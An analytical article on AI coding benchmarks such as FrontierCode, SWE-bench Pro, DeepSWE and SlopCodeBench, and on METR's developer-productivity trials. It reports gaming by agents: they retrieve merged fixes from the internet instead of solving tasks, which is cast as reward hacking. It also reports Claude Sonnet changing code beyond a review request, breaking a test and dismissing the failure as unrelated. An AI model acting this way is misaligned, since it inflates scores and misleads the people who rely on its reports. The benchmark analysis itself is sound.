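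Hyrax calls its 86.6% "a measurement of current state". By the time that figure was published, Fable 5 had more than doubled the top Diamond score.

The pass rates also show that the non-blockers have little effect on the scores. Opus 4.8 passed 14.5% of its Diamond runs and scored 13.4%, so its passing patches earned about 92% of the available marks on average. Fable 5 passed 30.2%, and its passing patches earned 97%. At least on these tasks, the score is therefore close to a plain pass rate, and it reveals little about which model's passing code is more elegant.

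### The rise in version 1.1

A month after the launch, Cognition was using a revised version of the benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 46.5% on the 100 Main tasks, 12 points above its June score. GPT-5.5 gained even more, rising from 25.5% in June, as reported in Anthropic's system card, to 43.0% on version 1.1. The model names and versions had not changed, so the most likely cause is a change in the benchmark or in how Cognition ran it.

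According to Epoch AI, version 1.1 began to distinguish legitimate internet use from consulting a source that contains the solution, and it gives 0 to any run flagged for the second. The code in these tasks comes from public projects, so an agent with a browser may be able to find the fix that the project merged. Cutting off the internet altogether would make the tasks less realistic, because a programmer may reasonably look up how a library works.

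Agents retrieve existing fixes often enough to distort a benchmark. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an agent to audit runs on SWE-bench Pro for Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool. The audit found that in 63% of the tasks Opus 4.8 solved at maximum effort, it had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Its score dropped sharply once Jain restricted internet access and sealed the project's history. Nobody has published a similar figure for FrontierCode's June runs, so it is unclear how many of them the new rule would have caught.

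The rule can't explain why scores rose, because giving more runs a 0 can only lower an average. Some other change must have raised scores by more than the rule lowered them. Cognition may have relaxed criteria that had failed valid patches, replaced some tasks, or run the models in better harnesses, but it isn't clear from Epoch AI's description which of these happened.

A little of the rise might come from comparing a pass rate with a score. Pan and colleagues head their table "pass rate", and a pass rate is always at least as high as the score. This could explain the whole rise only if GPT-5.5's passing patches earned 59% of the marks on average, which would give it a score of 25.5% with a pass rate of 43.0%. On Diamond, its passing patches earned about 89%.

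The revision also shrank Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on Main from about nine points to 3.5. Comparing scores across the two versions can lead to false conclusions. Cognition's own SWE-1.7 scored 42.3% in July, four points below Opus 4.8 on the same version but well above the 34.3% that Opus 4.8 scored on the earlier version in June.

Version 1.1 reports only Main and Extended scores, so there is no later Diamond score to compare with the 13.4%. The October score of 45.5% comes from different tasks, so comparing the two would misleadingly suggest that agents had become three times as good in four months.

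### The uneven fall in version 2.0

Cognition published scores for eight models on both version 1.1 and the harder version 2.0. The version 1.1 scores are for the Main set.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
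| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from less than 11 points on version 1.1 to almost 28 on version 2.0. Their order hardly changed, except that SWE-2 dropped three places and the bottom two swapped. The table dates from October, so it leaves out models released in November, and the top places may have changed since.

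Every model's score should fall on harder tasks, but it is unclear why the top two lost about 10 points each while the other six lost about 20 or more.

Version 2.0's longer list of blockers explains only part of this. If each model had faced 43% more blockers, each as hard as before and independent of the others, Opus 5.5 would have scored roughly 42%, SWE-2 37% and Kimi K3 31%. Opus 5.5 scored slightly above that estimate, and the other two scored well below theirs. The new tasks must also be harder in some way that affects the weaker models more, perhaps because the changes are larger or because the agent has to infer more of what the user wants.

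Another possibility is that some companies had trained their models in ways that suited version 1.1. Cognition is the most obvious one to suspect, since it wrote the benchmark and its own model, SWE-2, fell 26 points. But Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 grew slightly on the new tasks, from 5.8 points to 6.2. If the extra training had mostly taught SWE-2 the peculiarities of version 1.1, that lead should have shrunk. The cause of SWE-2's large drop was probably already present in Kimi K3.

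That doesn't rule out that Kimi K3 or the others trained on similar tasks. But the same thing happened on Terminal-Bench, which Cognition doesn't run. In the results Cognition published with SWE-2, the model narrowly beat GPT-6 Astra on version 2.1 but scored less than half as high as Astra on version 4. It seems more likely that the older tests had become too easy to separate these models than that FrontierCode 2.0 is unfair to six of them.

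Swyx predicted on Hacker News in June that the best score on Main would exceed 80% in less than a year. By October, the best score was 54.6%. Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0, so people may stop running the older version before anyone can check the prediction.

### How much of a gap is noise

Cognition published the June results without error bars. When a commenter asked why, Swyx replied that Diamond has only 50 tasks but 20 to 40 criteria for each. He also thought reasonable confidence intervals would take 50 or more runs, which he didn't see other people doing.

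The number of criteria doesn't make the scores much more reliable, because an agent that misunderstands a task may fail several criteria at once, and one failed blocker is enough for a 0 anyway. More runs would reduce the effect of luck in each attempt, but they wouldn't show how the scores might change if the maintainers had written a different 50 tasks.

The error can be estimated without more runs. If Opus 4.8 either always passed or always failed a given task, five runs would be no more informative than one, and its Diamond score of 13.4% would have a standard error of about five points. If all the tasks were equally hard, every run would count separately and the standard error would be about two points. The actual error is somewhere in between, which is enough to make the order of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 uncertain, because their scores were all within 2.5 points of each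 other.

The same goes for several rankings on version 2.0. SWE-2, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon are within 2.4 points of each other, so SWE-2 could easily have placed fourth instead of sixth. But the gap of more than 21 points between SWE-2 and Opus 5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

Reasoning effort complicates the comparison further. One commenter pointed out that Opus 4.8 scored 8.2% at low effort and only 5.9% at medium, presumably on Diamond. Noise could explain a difference that small. But LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at medium effort, and Cognition publishes each model's best result, so effort above medium apparently did not improve its score. The Fable 5 family, by contrast, rose from about 11.5% on Diamond at low effort to 30.9% at maximum.

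FrontierCode's limits on scope may be one reason extra effort can lower scores, because an agent with more time to think may find more things to change. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports Anthropic's statement that Opus 5, the previous model, misjudges the scope of tasks and over-engineers. Anthropic was explaining the model's weaknesses in biology, so applying this to code is a guess.

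Another commenter objected to comparing models at their best effort, since one company's "medium" may involve far more computation than another's. On one of Cognition's charts, GPT-5.5 reached 44.7% with about 21,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), while Opus 4.8 used 75,000 to reach 49.9%. The commenter suspected that GPT-5.5 would win with the same number of tokens. It might, but spending the extra tokens on several attempts would only help if something could pick out the good one, and nobody seems to have tested this.

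Swyx answered, correctly, that the launch post also charts scores against tokens and cost. When asked whether choosing the best effort setting favours models with more settings, he said Cognition had checked and found no meaningful effect on the ranking, and he summed up this part of his answer as "trust me bro".

Swyx said that Cognition ran each model in its developer's own harness, with GPT models in Codex and Claude models in Claude Code. He thought people overstate the advantage this gives, and mentioned that some models had done better in other harnesses. Still, the Center for AI Safety found a 12-point difference between harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, which is more than three times Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode version 1.1. That lead might be due to Claude Code as much as to the model. The comparison suits someone who plans to use a Claude model in Claude Code, but not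 someone building their own harness.

### Two versions of the 81% claim

Lu and colleagues first say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Later they use the 81% figure for "misclassification errors", which they define to include false negatives as well, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks".

Making fewer false positives is different from making fewer mistakes overall. Suppose SWE-bench Pro's grader makes 20 mistakes in 100 patches, ten of them false positives and ten false negatives. If another grader makes two false positives and ten false negatives, it has 80% fewer false positives but only 40% fewer mistakes. Both reductions could be 81% only if false negatives also fell by 81%, which would be quite a coincidence. One of the two sentences is probably loosely worded.

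The distinction matters because a stricter grader tends to accept fewer bad patches but reject more good ones. A grader that rejected every patch would have no false positives. FrontierCode is strict, so a sceptic would find a low false positive rate easier to believe and would want to see the false negative rate. Lu and colleagues chart both rates, which they say come from an analysis of agent trajectories, the records of what agents did during their runs. They don't explain who decided which patches were really wrong, or how.

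The false-positive rate also depends on its denominator. If Cognition counted false positives as a share of all runs, a hard benchmark would automatically look better, because fewer patches pass and so fewer can pass wrongly.

Lu and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the 81% that FrontierCode's scores are "the most accurate ranking currently available". Better grading of each patch helps, but a ranking's accuracy also depends on the number of tasks, the harnesses and the choice of reasoning effort. The comparison is also out of date because it predates the October repair of SWE-bench Pro.

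Contrary to what Hyrax wrote, METR's finding couldn't have validated the 81%, because METR's study came before FrontierCode and didn't cover SWE-bench Pro.

### Private tasks and a language model as judge

Most of what is known about SWE-bench's faults comes from outsiders who could read its tasks. Outsiders can't do the same for FrontierCode, because Cognition has kept all but a few example tasks private to keep them out of training data. Lu and colleagues said they had no current plans to release the tasks. In the same week, a Hacker News user asked Swyx whether there were plans to make them public, and he answered "yep". He may have meant only some of them, since he also expected a public version to "saturate very very quickly" and hoped to fund a held-out version based on problems from business customers.

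Keeping the tasks private hides the requests and rubrics but not the underlying code. Digital Applied mentions tasks that fix bugs in aiohttp, a Python networking library, and strengthen part of the database tool Prisma. Both projects are public, so a model could have seen the merged fixes in training. It would still have to meet criteria it had never seen, which makes memorising a fix less useful than on SWE-bench.

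Cognition offers the FrontierCode evaluation to any company that develops models, and Artificial Analysis runs version 2.0 itself. An independent run can reveal a mistake in how Cognition ran a model or added up its results, but not a bad rubric, because it uses the same rubrics.

Swyx estimated that a language model judges about 60% of the criteria and said that a maintainer had validated every rubric. This validation shows that the instructions were sensible, but not how often the model follows them correctly. To measure that, maintainers would have to grade a sample of patches themselves and compare their decisions with the model's. Lu and colleagues describe no such comparison.

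The effect of a judging error depends on whether the criterion is a blocker. Most criteria for style and readability are non-blockers, and passing patches earn nearly all the marks, so mistakes there could move a score by only a few points. Wrongly failing a good patch on a blocker gives it a 0. If a language model judged five of a task's blockers and wrongly failed good work 2% of the time on each, about one good patch in ten would score 0. The reverse error would let bad patches through. Without knowing how many blockers rely on a language model, nobody outside Cognition can say which kind of error affects scores more.

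The total scores also don't show why patches fail. A commenter who runs an automated coding system asked Swyx whether the lost points were mostly for incorrect code or for ignoring a project's conventions, because he would handle the two differently. The launch post doesn't break the scores down this way, so readers can't compare FrontierCode's failures with the reasons METR's maintainers gave for rejecting patches.

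### Cognition's stake in the results

The people who built FrontierCode also train models that compete on it. All ten researchers named on the launch post are also credited on *SWE-1.7*, published a month later. *SWE-1.7* says they had been refining principles of good software engineering "both in evaluation, with FrontierCode, and now in training".

Cognition could benefit from having designed FrontierCode even without training its models on the benchmark's tasks. It knows better than anyone what the rubrics reward, and can build training exercises that reward the same things. This would be a good way to improve a model if FrontierCode measures good engineering, but competitors who haven't seen the rubrics start at a disadvantage.

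The low score of Cognition's own model, SWE-1.6, in June is now weak evidence that the benchmark is fair. SWE-1.6 scored 9.4% on version 1.1, and its successor scored 42.3%. Much of the improvement came from starting with a stronger model, Kimi K2.7, which scored 30.1% before Cognition trained it further.

Cognition's training added about 12 points on FrontierCode, nine on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and four on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain was largest on Cognition's own benchmark, but Kimi K2.7 already scored over 70% on the other two before this training and had less room to improve there. The training recovered about 17% of the points Kimi K2.7 had been missing on FrontierCode, 32% on Terminal-Bench and 16% on SWE-bench Multilingual. If the model had been trained to do well on FrontierCode in particular, one would expect the largest share to be on that benchmark.

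This and SWE-2's poor showing on version 2.0 make deliberate favouritism unlikely. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, because Cognition decides when to revise the benchmark, which tasks to include and which results to announce. Its announcement of SWE-2, for example, was accurate but made the model look much closer to the best ones than version 2.0 did seven weeks later.

### No score for human patches

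None of these results shows how people would do on FrontierCode. Experienced programmers may score close to 100%, or they may fail half the tasks. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that projects had already merged, and without that comparison METR would have overstated the agents' shortcomings.

Cognition has some human solutions, from the authors who calibrated the rubrics and the researchers who tried out the tasks, but Lu and colleagues report no scores for either group. The authors' solutions wouldn't be a fair baseline anyway, because the authors knew the rubric and were aiming for particular scores.

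The patches that projects actually merged would be a better starting point. FrontierCode's reference solutions differ from them in 60% of the tasks in the first version and 80% in version 2.0. A reference solution can differ by a single extra test, and some tasks combine several pull requests or ask for something slightly different from the original, so these differences don't mean that most merged patches would fail. Merged patches presumably do well on the remaining 40% of tasks in the first version and 20% in version 2.0, where Cognition used the merged code unchanged. Nobody has published a result for the other tasks.

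Still, the audits and extra blockers in version 2.0 suggest but don't prove that FrontierCode's bar is higher than the one these projects normally apply. Cognition says in its launch post that "any PR that satisfies these standards would actually be approved", but it doesn't say that maintainers would reject every patch that fails. Maintainers often merge imperfect code.

They can also ask for changes first, whereas an agent in FrontierCode gets no feedback. A commenter suggested adding a simulated reviewer and measuring how much help each model needed to reach an acceptable patch. Swyx agreed that this would be interesting, but said it would be harder to automate and that Cognition cared more about agents that work without supervision. The commenter's measure would be more useful to anyone who does supervise an agent.

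A human baseline could change how readers interpret the scores. An agent that scores 45% would be almost two-thirds of the way to matching merged patches if those patches passed 70% of the time under version 2.0's rubrics, but less than halfway if they always passed. Cognition has the patches and the grading software, so it could measure this baseline fairly easily for every task where the original pull request implements the same request.

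## How to read a headline coding score

A coding benchmark's test score gives the share of tasks on which an agent's patch passed. Someone deciding whether to use the agent would rather know how often it produces a mergeable patch, which takes a second number:

share of tasks with a mergeable patch = test score × share of passing patches that are mergeable

Suppose a hypothetical Model A passes the tests on 80% of tasks, and maintainers would merge 45% of its passing patches. It then produces a mergeable patch on 36% of tasks. If Model B passes on only 70% of tasks but maintainers would merge 60% of its passing patches, it produces a mergeable patch on 42%. Model B is therefore the better choice for a project that wants patches it can merge, even though Model A scores ten points higher on the leaderboard.

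METR's sample contains a mild case of this: GPT-5 narrowly beat Claude 4 Opus on the tests but did worse with the maintainers.

### Why "half" is not a fixed discount

Halving every test score to reflect METR's "roughly half" cannot change how models rank, because the discount is the same for each. With the two invented scores, Model A still leads, 40% to 35%. The share of passing patches that would be merged has to be measured on each model's own patches, since it varied between models even within METR's sample.

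The discount also depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* looked at 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to make a program faster. Projects merged 57% of them overall, 64% in small repositories and 44% in large ones. The merge rate varied even more between agents. These pull requests hadn't all passed a fixed set of tests, so the percentages can't go into the formula, but they make a single discount for all projects look implausible.

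Moving to another benchmark causes a further problem. The formula assumes that no maintainer would merge a patch that failed the tests. Without that assumption, it needs another term:

mergeable share = (test score × mergeable share of passing patches) + (failure rate × mergeable share of failing patches)

METR set the last term to zero for SWE-bench Verified. Doing so would be riskier for the original SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI found many broken tasks in it. Suppose a model passes 60% of tasks, and maintainers would merge half of its passing patches and a fifth of its failing ones. The mergeable share is then 38%, but setting the last term to zero would give 30%.

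FrontierCode scores don't need to be halved, because the benchmark's blockers already represent a maintainer's objections. Halving a score would count those objections twice.

METR's figure may also go out of date even if the models don't change. METR notes that maintainers' standards could shift as agents write and review more of the code.

### Do the rankings agree?

None of this would matter much for choosing a model if the models that did best on tests also wrote the most mergeable code. In September, Cognition published a table of seven models' scores on both FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE 1.1, which allows a rough check.

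Epoch AI describes Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark as 113 long tasks that the company wrote from scratch for 91 open-source repositories. A hand-written program checks how the agent's code behaves, but the grading doesn't cover tidiness.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (1st) | 74.1% (1st) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% (2nd) | 67.4% (6th) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 73.0% (2nd) |
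| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% (4th) | 67.5% (5th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% (5th) | 72.7% (3rd) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (6th) | 68.5% (4th) |
| SWE-1.7 | 42.0% (7th) | 37.7% (7th) |

Seven models make 21 pairs, and the two benchmarks put 15 of those pairs in the same order. But 11 of the 15 include either GPT-6 Astra, which comes first on both benchmarks, or SWE-1.7, which comes last on both. Among the other five models, only four of the ten pairs are in the same order, slightly fewer than the five expected by chance.

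Much of that disagreement could be noise. The middle five models are within seven points of each other on FrontierCode and within six on DeepSWE, and each score probably has a standard error of at least two points. Both benchmarks can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but they aren't much help in choosing between models a few points apart.

Claude Fable 5.1 is almost six points behind SWE-2 on DeepSWE but about a point ahead on FrontierCode. It may write tidier patches, but the different harnesses could also explain the reversal. Claude models can use Claude Code on FrontierCode, while every model on DeepSWE's public leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent.

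The gap between two models can vary widely by benchmark. SWE-1.7 trails Kimi K3 by two points on FrontierCode and by 31 on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's long tasks may have been too difficult for it.

Rankings based on code quality can also change when the benchmark does. On 27 July, Snorkel AI (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.4% on Senior SWE-bench, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 25.0% and almost five points behind Claude Fable 5. By the end of the month, Snorkel AI had revised the leaderboard, and Sol was tied with Fable 5 for first place.

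### Would better instructions or a review close the gap?

METR suspects that better prompting would fix many of the faults its maintainers found. If so, part of the gap between passing tests and being mergeable comes from how people use the models rather than from what the models can do. Several researchers have tried the obvious remedies, but nearly all of them measured whether more patches passed the tests, so their results are only indirect evidence about mergeability.

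The easiest remedy is a file of project guidelines such as AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four agents with and without such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate slightly and files written by a language model lowered it slightly, but neither effect was statistically significant. With both kinds, the agents took more steps and cost more to run. A smaller experiment on three Python projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no benefit for correctness and ruled out a gain larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the guidelines did stop agents from running the full set of tests unnecessarily.

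This isn't very surprising, because a rule about naming or formatting won't help an agent find a bug. The agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* generally followed their instructions, so the files may well have made the code more acceptable to a maintainer in ways that no test could detect. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews this research and cites one study in which the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". FrontierCode's scope limits enforce something similar.

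Guidelines aren't enough on their own, since every agent in FrontierCode gets them and still fails most of the hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues didn't publish scores without the guidelines, so it is unclear how much worse the agents would have done.

A second remedy is to have an AI review the patch before anyone else sees it. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an agent used written guidance to review its own patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The pass-or-fail result was the same before and after the review for 490 tasks. In a separate comparison on 44 tasks, the agent solved 33 before any review, 32 after an ordinary review and 33 after a guided one.

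The review did change 86 of the 405 patches that passed both times, though. Those changes might have made the patches better or worse for a maintainer, but the tests couldn't detect the difference.

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) shows more clearly what such changes look like. Imbue, an AI company, had one agent write a patch for a SWE-bench Pro task, a second review it and a third address the comments. The average test score didn't change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score didn't change at all, including some where the reviewer had found a real problem. In one patch, the program never recorded that it had finished loading some information, so it reloaded the information on every call. The third agent fixed this, but this didn't change any test result.

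The third agent sometimes did harm. In one task, a reviewer asked only for more tests of a correct fix to how a browser reads colours. Claude Sonnet added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test, then dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

Longer comments made this worse. Sonnet restructured eight files when it was given a full explanation of three small problems in another patch, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 out of 17 to eight. When it was given only a summary, it fixed all three problems in four lines and broke nothing. Imbue found that letting the agent skip anything it wasn't sure about prevented the worst damage.

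AI reviewers also often accept wrong patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) gave 55 plausible but wrong patches to three Claude models, each at three levels of effort. The models accepted the wrong patch in 290 of 495 reviews (59%). More effort helped. Opus rejected 22% of the patches for the right reason at low effort and 40% at high effort. The reviews that accepted a patch often described its defect anyway.

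*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared AI reviewers with human reviewers on 350 pull requests. Eight leading models, shown only the changed code, found 15% to 31% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised. An agent that reviews its own patch this way would probably miss most of what a maintainer would object to.

The third remedy is to tell the agent what is wrong and let it try again, as people do every day. Nobody appears to have tested this on METR's rejected patches, although METR has the maintainers' comments. The available evidence comes from real pull requests. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compared reviewers' comments on 2,035 merged and 483 rejected pull requests from agents. Documentation accounted for 13.0% of the comments on merged requests and 10.1% on rejected ones, and style for 10.6% and 8.9%. The researchers attribute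 these differences to reviewers spending time on polish once they believe the main logic is sound.

The differences are small, but they suggest that style and documentation faults often get fixed and don't prevent a merge. Farrag also cites a study by Nachuma and Zibran (2026) in which reviewer engagement correlated most strongly with merging. That may be because feedback improves patches, or because reviewers spend their time on patches that already look promising.

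METR's suspicion remains plausible but untested. An agent given a maintainer's comments would presumably repair some of its rejected patches, particularly those whose only faults are in style. Guidelines and automated reviews are easier to provide, but there is no good evidence yet that they would lead to the same repairs.

### What untidy code costs later

The usual argument for caring about style in a working program is that messy code makes the next change harder, even for a user who doesn't have to satisfy a maintainer. SWE-bench can't test whether it does, because each task ends with a single patch.

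*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. An agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program to a specification. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and has to extend its existing code without any record of the earlier conversation.

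In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching through code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters its Python rules throughout the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it later. The agent can't see the tests, and it has to choose the design because the specifications describe only what the program should do.

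Orlanski and colleagues grade each checkpoint in three ways. The "strict" score requires the program to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The "isolated" score leaves out the earlier tests, and the "core" score counts only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

They also measure two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match a known wasteful pattern. Erosion captures how far the program's complexity has piled up in a few large functions. For each function:

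mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is roughly the number of separate routes through a function, so each "if" adds one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines each with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have a combined mass of 80, so erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or 0.67.

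That is close to the agents' average of 0.68. The 473 open-source Python projects that Orlanski and colleagues measured for comparison averaged 0.34. Verbosity averaged 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for the projects. Agents' code usually got worse as they worked, with erosion rising over the course of 77% of their attempts, compared with 53% of the projects' histories. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model repeated the same handling code for each of seven options.

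The paper also reports that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code as in people's, but this result is harder to interpret. Growth was measured per checkpoint for agents and per commit (a saved set of changes) in real projects for people. A checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while many commits change only a few lines, so erosion would probably grow more per checkpoint even if people had written both.

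All 15 models in the paper failed at least one test on every problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8%. Strict scoring is harsh because a mistake at the second checkpoint can make all the later ones fail. Core scores were far higher, up to 67.3%.

Newer models have improved on this only slightly. In a November copy of the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, GPT-6 Astra had the highest strict score, 16.3% (32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5). Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest core score, 74.0%, but its best strict score was 14.3%.

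Verbosity improved more. GPT-6 Astra's was 0.16 at its highest effort, below the average for the human projects, although its erosion was still 0.56. Some of the improvement may be due to differences in prompts. The leaderboard doesn't show which prompt each entry used, and GPT-5.4's three entries match the paper's results for three different prompts.

When Orlanski and colleagues tested those prompts, which listed bad habits for the agent to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. With the prompts, most models' code started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

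The tidier runs did not pass more of the later checkpoints, as they should have if untidy code were the main reason agents failed them. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and the average across three models fell by 2.4 points. SlopCodeBench therefore shows convincingly that agents' code gets messier, but not that the mess makes them fail. Its problems may be too short for the mess to cause failures, since the duplicate helper in the shop example might do no damage for years.

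### From scores to hours saved

Even the true share of mergeable patches wouldn't show how much time an agent saves, because that also depends on how long it takes to check patches and repair the bad ones. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand and an agent produces a mergeable patch 40% of the time. If checking a patch takes 10 minutes and repairing a bad one takes 30, the average is 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28 minutes, and the agent saves more than half the time. If checking takes 20 minutes and repairs take 70, the average is 62 minutes, which is 2 minutes longer than doing the task by hand.

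Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how AI affects the time developers take to finish tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

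That result is now mainly of historical interest because the models and tools have changed. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Tasks with AI took the original developers 18% less time (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

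METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruiting harder. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while they waited, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

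The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) was more confident about the direction, saying the data suggest that recent models materially speed up developers.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the developers and tasks. The overall estimate was about 20%, but its assumptions deliberately favoured AI and the author doesn't offer it as a best guess.

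METR is considering other designs, such as short, intensive experiments or assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Epoch AI looked at finished work instead. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex repository, dated April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor's merged work totaled more than 24 hours by these estimates.

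This approach avoids counting patches that pass tests but are never merged, because it includes only merged changes. However, it values a change by the effort needed to reproduce it, so a 300-line change that should have been 100 lines could count as more work.

Developers probably work faster with recent agents, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much faster, and there is no way to calculate one from a benchmark score.

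### What to ask about a published score

Five questions are usually enough to work out what a headline score means.

- **Who or what graded it?** It could be tests, a language model, a maintainer or some combination. Even the choice of language model matters. When Snorkel AI replaced its single judge with a panel of two, scores fell by about 4% on average.
- **Which tasks?** A score on the hardest third of a benchmark won't predict results on routine fixes, and a score on small Python bugs won't predict results on a large C++ project. The version of the benchmark matters too, as FrontierCode's changes showed.
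- **Which harness?** The effect differs between models. In CAIS's tests on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 gained about four points from using Codex instead of a bare command line, while the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano gained almost 15 and overtook the larger model's command-line score.
- **How many attempts?** Some tables count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time would solve about 94% of tasks at least once in four tries, if the tries were independent. That is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. Averaging over several runs, as FrontierCode does, is fairer.
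- **How would people have done?** METR's golden patches are one of the few human baselines available. SlopCodeBench has only half of one. Its 473 projects show how tidy people's code usually is, but no programmer has attempted the 36 problems, so it is unclear whether 16.3% is a bad score.
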